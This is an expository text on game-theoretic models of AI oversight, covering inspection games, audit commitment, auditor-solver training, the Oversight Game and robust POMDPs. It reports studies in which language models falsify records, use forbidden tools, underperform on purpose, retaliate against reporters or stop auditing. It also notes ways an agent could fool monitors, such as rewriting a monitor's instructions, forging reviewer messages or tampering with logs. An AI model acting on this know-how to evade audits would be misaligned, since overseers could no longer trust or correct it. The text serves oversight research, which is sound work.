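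Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, point out two drawbacks of using equilibria as solutions. A game may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and an equilibrium doesn't specify what a player should do if the other one departs from it. Their alternative, the interactive POMDP, models the problem from a single player's point of view. The hidden state includes both the state of the world and a model of the other player. That model can be as simple as a fixed probability for each action, or it can include the other player's beliefs and preferences and assume that it chooses rationally. The player uses each signal to update its beliefs about both the world and the other player.

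Their example adds a second player to the problem of the tiger behind a door. Whenever either player opens a door, the tiger's position is randomly reset. An ordinary POMDP can represent the other player's resets only as noise, which makes every earlier growl less informative. In the interactive version, the decision-maker can infer when the other player has probably opened a door, based on what that player is likely to have heard and on door creaks that are 90% reliable.

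For an overseer, the hidden state could include the agent's goals and its beliefs about the overseer. Those beliefs may include beliefs about the overseer's beliefs about the agent, and so on. In general, an algorithm can only approximate the best policy when this nesting is infinite, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop at a finite level. A level-0 player treats the other player's actions as noise and solves an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 player models the other as level 0, a level-2 player models the other as level 1 or lower, and so on.

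If the decision-maker considers M models at each of l levels, it has to solve about M^l POMDPs. Ten models and three levels give about 1,000. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) represents the beliefs at each level by random samples. This makes the beliefs easier to track but doesn't reduce the number of possible policies.

A player that stops at a finite level can also fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. The framework assumes that neither player can directly change the other's model. Switching off a logging service does not violate this assumption, because the service can be part of the state, but rewriting an automated monitor's instructions would.

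### An inspection game

Inspection games are a much simpler way to study an overseer and an agent with different goals. Suppose misbehaviour gains the agent 2 if the overseer misses it and costs the agent 8 if the overseer catches it. Undetected harm costs the overseer 10. An audit costs 1, detects misbehaviour 90% of the time, prevents any harm it detects and never raises a false alarm. The average payoffs are:

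| | Overseer audits | Overseer does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent misbehaves | Agent −7, overseer −2 | Agent 2, overseer −10 |
| Agent behaves | Agent 0, overseer −1 | Agent 0, overseer 0 |

As in the earlier example of an agent that reacts to inspections, no fixed pair of choices is stable, so both sides randomise in the only equilibrium. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) gives this result for a general version of the game in which inspections sometimes fail.

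Let a be the probability of an audit, m the probability of misbehaviour and d the detection rate. On average, misbehaviour gains the agent

2 × (1 − a × d) − 8 × a × d = 2 − 10 × a × d,

which is zero when a = 0.2 ÷ d. An audit costs the overseer 1 and prevents an average loss of 10 × m × d, so the overseer is indifferent when m = 0.1 ÷ d. Lower detection rates raise both probabilities:

| Detection rate | Audits | Misbehaviour | Tasks with undetected harm | Overseer's loss per task |
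|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22% | 11% | 9% | 1.11 |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 16% | 2.00 |
| 25% | 80% | 40% | 32% | 4.00 |
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 85% | 9.50 |

Below a detection rate of 20%, even auditing every task does not deter the agent. At 15%, the agent still gains 0.5 on average by misbehaving. The overseer should audit every task anyway, because each audit costs 1 and prevents a loss of 1.5. Below 10%, an audit costs more than the loss it prevents.

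*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) emphasises that each player's equilibrium probability depends only on the other player's payoffs. A harsher penalty therefore reduces auditing, not misbehaviour. If the agent's penalty rose from 8 to 18, the overseer would cut audits from 22% of tasks to 11%, and the agent would still misbehave 11% of the time. Halving the cost of an audit would halve misbehaviour.

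The equilibrium assumes perfectly rational players who randomise deliberately. Adding levels of reasoning in an interactive POMDP doesn't lead to it. Suppose a level-0 agent assumes that the overseer audits half of all tasks at random. Misbehaviour would then lose it 2.5 on average, so it behaves. A level-1 overseer predicts this and doesn't audit. A level-2 agent predicts that and misbehaves, so a level-3 overseer audits everything. A level-4 agent then behaves again, so the model's prediction depends on the level at which the modeller stops.

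### Committing to an audit rate

The overseer does much better by committing in advance to an audit rate slightly above the equilibrium rate. At a 23% audit rate, the agent loses 0.07 on average by misbehaving, so a rational agent behaves. The overseer then loses only the 0.23 spent on audits, compared with 1.11 without commitment.

A commitment to audit is hard to keep. If the policy works, the audits find nothing, and an overseer free to reconsider would save money by skipping the next one. The agent also has to believe that the audits will continue. One practical way to commit might be to have a program select tasks at random and block their release until someone has audited them.

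*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector who has fewer inspections than time periods, where the other side can count the inspections. If the inspector can commit to a suitable random schedule, the other side complies as long as inspections remain. An overseer with a limited audit budget therefore has a reason to hide from the agent how many audits are left.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies audits when many agents report private information, as when people apply for a benefit. The principal, such as a government agency, announces and commits to an audit probability for each possible claim. If the agents' best responses allow several equilibria, the principal gets the one that is worst for it. The paper gives a fast algorithm for finding an almost optimal policy, but shows that an exactly optimal one may not exist.

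One of their examples shows why. Half of the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. An honest claim for the lower payment is worth 3 to the principal, an honest claim for the higher payment is worth 4, and a false claim is worth nothing. Each audit costs the principal 1, and an applicant caught falsely claiming the higher payment is penalized 4. If the principal audits a share p of the higher claims, an applicant who qualifies for 1 gets 2 − 4p on average by lying and 1 by being honest. Lying is therefore worse for the applicant when p exceeds 25%.

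Just above 25%, the principal's average payoff is almost 1.875 per applicant. At exactly 25%, applicants are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and in the worst equilibrium everyone who could gain from lying does so, which reduces the payoff to 0.25. The principal does slightly better the closer it gets to 25%, provided it stays above it. In practice, this suggests leaving a margin, especially if the overseer has only estimated the agent's payoffs.

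If the principal commits to an audit policy, higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help the principal. In the equilibrium without commitment, however, a harsher penalty leaves the overseer's loss at 1.11. Das and colleagues also find that adjusting audit rates to the overall pattern of claims brings no further gain under their assumptions. They assume that no single applicant can noticeably affect the pattern, which would be false for an AI agent that does most of an organisation's work. They also assume that an audit always reveals a false claim and that the penalty is at least as large as the payment. This excludes the case in which even constant auditing fails to deter false claims.

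### Training the auditor as well as the agent

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns the inspection game into a training method. One language model, the solver, answers problems, and another, the auditor, decides whether to challenge the answers. The paper draws on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime, in which a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment.

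Their basic model has an equilibrium like the one above, in which the solver's penalty affects only how often the auditor audits. They also allow for false accusations. If the solver always loses 10 when an audit goes against it, whether or not the accusation is true, the audit rate needed to deter it is

gain from misbehaviour ÷ (10 × J),

where J is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. With a gain of 2, a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, this is 23.5%. False accusations weaken deterrence because they also punish good behaviour.

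The auditor also has less reason to audit as the solver's behaviour improves. The proposed remedy is a controller that changes both models' rewards during training. It tries one of eight sets of rewards at a time, scores the results on separate problems and increasingly favours the sets that have worked well, while still trying the others. Correct code that the auditor leaves alone scores 1, a bug the auditor catches scores 0.5, declining to answer scores 0.1 and a bug the auditor misses scores −1.

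In the experiment, both models were copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small openly available model. The solver wrote a program or declined, and the auditor wrote a single test meant to expose a bug or declined. The share of all samples in which the solver submitted wrong code changed as follows:

| Training method | Wrong code on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |
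| Both trained, simple right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
| Both trained, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Both trained, changing rewards | 28.6% |

Much of the improvement came from declining to answer. The final solver mostly declined problems it would have got wrong. When the researchers forced it to attempt them, it failed on 86%, compared with 58% of all problems. On a separate programming benchmark, it submitted wrong code for 57% of problems, compared with 84% for the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards. But it solved fewer problems, and by the researchers' measure of value it did worse than the untrained model.

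The fixed default rewards produced the failure described in the theory. Midway through training, the auditor declined to test 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues explain that correct solutions had become common, so the auditor had little reason to inspect. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because about 60% of the solver's held-out samples were still wrong at the end. The rewards may also have encouraged the auditor to decline, since it lost 2 points for an unusable test and 1 for a false alarm but nothing for declining to test wrong code.

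Each method had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The rewards also came from running reliable tests on the code, and an overseer who sees only a perceived output could not supply those rewards.

For tasks without such tests, the researchers suggest sending every answer that the auditor flags to a more reliable judge, along with a random share of the rest, chosen after the solver and auditor have finished. An auditor that never flags anything then can't hide all the solver's errors, but deterrence in that case depends entirely on the random reviews. With the payoffs of the inspection game and a judge who detects 90% of misbehaviour, the judge would have to review more than 22% of the answers to deter it.

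### Do penalties mean anything to a trained model?

Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" in a narrow sense. A model has an incentive to do something if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. Penalties during training can therefore work as incentives. After deployment, a model's weights usually stay fixed, so a penalty can change its behaviour only if the model reads or remembers something about the penalty and responds.

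In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested this in a simulated town whose inhabitants were all Grok models. The agents could steal, punch each other and set fire to buildings. They could also report crimes, and the offender then received a sanction. In one study, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Some agents also retaliated against those who had reported them.

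One agent, whose prompt had set it up as an offender, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in that study. The result therefore shows that sanctions did not override that agent's instructions, but it is weak evidence about agents in general. There was some sign of deterrence among the other agents. Reporters could prove 92% of their reports when they could use a signed record of every action as evidence, and 42% when they had only witnesses. Crime was lower with the record in four of five paired runs.

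Blocking crimes worked better than punishing them. When a rule blocked harmful actions before they took effect, it stopped 341 attempts in 18 runs and no crimes occurred. The authors designed the record system they were testing, but they registered their studies in advance and reported every run.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, compared several influences on whether seven openly available models would falsify a record, use a forbidden tool or deliberately answer badly. Changing the stakes, for instance by adding an incentive, had mixed effects. Reasons and opportunities to do these things had more consistent effects. A prompt that implied an alternative way of reporting raised the average rate of falsification from 1.2% to 24.8%. In 18 of 21 comparisons, models were more likely to use a forbidden tool when the permitted one had failed permanently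 than when it was temporarily unavailable.

The condition closest to an audit was telling the models that they were being evaluated. This tended to reduce falsification and the use of forbidden tools, but only weakly. It also tended to lower accuracy on hazardous questions relative to harmless ones, which in that task meant an increase in deliberate underperformance.

Stakes can still matter a great deal to some models. In the promise-breaking experiment described earlier, reinforcement learning made a model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Plausibly, models respond to the kinds of reward that shaped them in training, and much less reliably to a penalty that someone only announces. An overseer therefore can't assume they can set the agent's loss, which is 8 in the inspection game.

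This uncertainty affects how much to audit. Suppose the overseer fears that the agent ignores penalties and will always misbehave:

| Overseer's policy | Loss if penalties deter the agent | Loss if the agent always misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to auditing 23% of tasks | 0.23 | 8.16 |
| Audit every task | 1.00 | 2.00 |

If the overseer puts the chance that the agent ignores penalties above 11%, auditing everything has the lower expected loss, at least until the first audits show which kind of agent it is. Audits still help against an agent that can't be deterred, because they prevent the harm they detect.

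### The Oversight Game and its guarantee

A different approach is to design the interaction so that the agent's interest in acting alone can't conflict with the human's. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) place a simple layer around an existing AI system whose own policy stays fixed and may be unsafe. At each step, that policy proposes an action, and the AI and the human choose at the same time how to handle it:

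| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| AI asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can replace the action or shut the system down |

The human can't intervene if the AI acts without asking, so safety depends on the AI's willingness to ask. Overman and Bayati prove that, under two assumptions, if the AI gains by switching from asking to acting without asking in some state, the switch can't make the human worse off.

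The first assumption is that the game is a Markov potential game. This means that a single function Φ, the potential, accounts for everything a player can gain or lose by changing its own policy. Each player's value then has two parts:

AI's value = Φ(both policies) + U_AI(human's policy),
human's value = Φ(both policies) + U_H(AI's policy).

The AI's choice doesn't affect U_AI, so if switching from asking to playing raises the AI's value, it must raise Φ by the same amount. That increase in Φ also adds to the human's value, but the switch may change U_H as well. The second assumption, called the ask-burden assumption, is that U_H doesn't fall when the AI plays instead of asking. Adding the two changes shows that the human's value rises too.

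The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the ask-burden assumption. This assumption excludes a human who benefits from questions in a way that Φ doesn't capture, such as by keeping their skills up. The guarantee also can't apply to an agent like the one in the inspection game. Misbehaviour there raises the agent's payoff by 2 and lowers the overseer's by 10, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

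The simplest way to satisfy both is to give the AI and the human the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, questions and oversight. The theorem is then nearly trivial, since whatever benefits one player benefits the other equally. Under this shared reward, Overman and Bayati also prove that if any pair of policies avoids all unsafe actions, some pair does so with the least oversight, and neither player can safely reduce that oversight by changing only its own policy.

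The result holds approximately if the rewards differ slightly. Suppose each player's reward is a shared part plus a private part of at most κ per step. An AI that gains by playing instead of asking can then reduce the human's total discounted reward by at most 4κ ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 40, close to the penalty of 50 for an unsafe action in the paper's grid experiment, which uses the same discount factor. Even a small private part can leave room for substantial harm.

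In that experiment, an AI had learned an efficient route before lava appeared on it. The simulated human had no information about the goal and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. After training, the two players avoided the lava completely and still reached the goal. Questions and oversight occurred at about 28% of steps.

A second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant had to carry out vague instructions with tools such as email and payment services. Another language model, trained on the same reward as the assistant, played the human, and the researchers specified in advance where the risks were. At risky points, the trained assistant asked 99.4% of the time and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe points, the figures were 3.9% and 2.7%. The results show that two cooperative models can learn to coordinate, but not that an agent with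 other goals would ask, or that a person would recognise a risky step from a partial view.

### Planning against the worst kernel

An overseer who doesn't know the agent's goals can instead plan for the worst case. A robust POMDP replaces a single set of probabilities with a range, and the decision-maker chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over that range. *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization* (Suilen, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) does this for uncertain transition probabilities, in problems with up to hundreds of thousands of states. The same idea applies to an uncertain observation kernel.

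Planning for the worst case can increase losses when the monitor works well. In the running example, approving everything loses $1.00 per task. Stopping every flagged output loses $0.595 if the monitor detects 90% of harmful outputs, but $1.095 if it detects only 40%. When the overseer knows only that the detection rate is between 40% and 95%, the robust policy is therefore to ignore the monitor and approve everything. If the rate is really 90%, this policy loses $0.405 more per task than stopping flagged outputs, which is the monitor's entire value.

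In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) take a policy as given and calculate how far the observation probabilities can shift before the policy loses more than an acceptable amount of value. Raising the limit on the shift adds possible cases without removing any, so the guaranteed value cannot rise. Their algorithm can therefore find the largest acceptable limit by repeatedly halving the range of possible limits.

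The limit is easy to calculate for the running example. If each probability in the kernel can be wrong by up to δ, stopping flagged outputs loses at most

0.595 + 10.9 × δ dollars per task.

This loss reaches $1.00 when δ is 3.7 percentage points, mainly because a small rise in the false-alarm rate affects so many harmless outputs. If the overseer instead pays $2 for a reliable inspection of each flagged output, the worst loss is about 0.217 + 2.96 × δ, which reaches $1.00 when δ is about 26 percentage points. Inspecting flagged outputs is therefore much less sensitive to errors in the kernel.

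It also matters whether the worst kernel can change over time. Kraske and colleagues distinguish errors that depend only on the state and action from errors that can also depend on the history. Their example is a rover that checks the size and texture of sand before crossing it. Large, angular sand is impassable, but the rover will enter it if it reads the size correctly and then misreads the texture as smooth. If it has misread the size as small, the same texture error keeps it out. A fixed texture error therefore harms the rover in the first case and helps it in the second, while an error that depends on the history can do harm in both.

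The second kind is closer to an agent that knows what the overseer has already seen. It gives a lower guarantee, but the algorithm runs in polynomial time, while fixed errors can take exponential time.

Either guarantee covers only the kernels in the set. Kraske and colleagues assume that a signal with zero probability in the original model still has zero probability in every alternative. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) similarly assumes that each transition is possible in all the models or in none. These assumptions suit a sensor that drifts, but not an agent that can forge a message from a reviewer or write to a log that the modeller thought it couldn't reach.

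Ranges estimated from past data can also be too narrow. Claude Code's earlier classifier had an estimated miss rate of about 8% to 30% on real cases, but the miss rate in the outside stress test of auto mode was 81%. A policy designed for a worst-case miss rate of about 30% would have had no guarantee in the stress test, which varied only the tasks. An agent that adapts to the monitor could widen the gap.

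Widening the set to cover everything an agent could do also fails, because the set would then include a monitor that flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often, and the robust policy would be to ignore the flags. To benefit from a monitor, the overseer has to rule out some kinds of interference, for example by keeping the log on a machine the agent can't access. The robust POMDP assumes that this restriction holds and can't check it.
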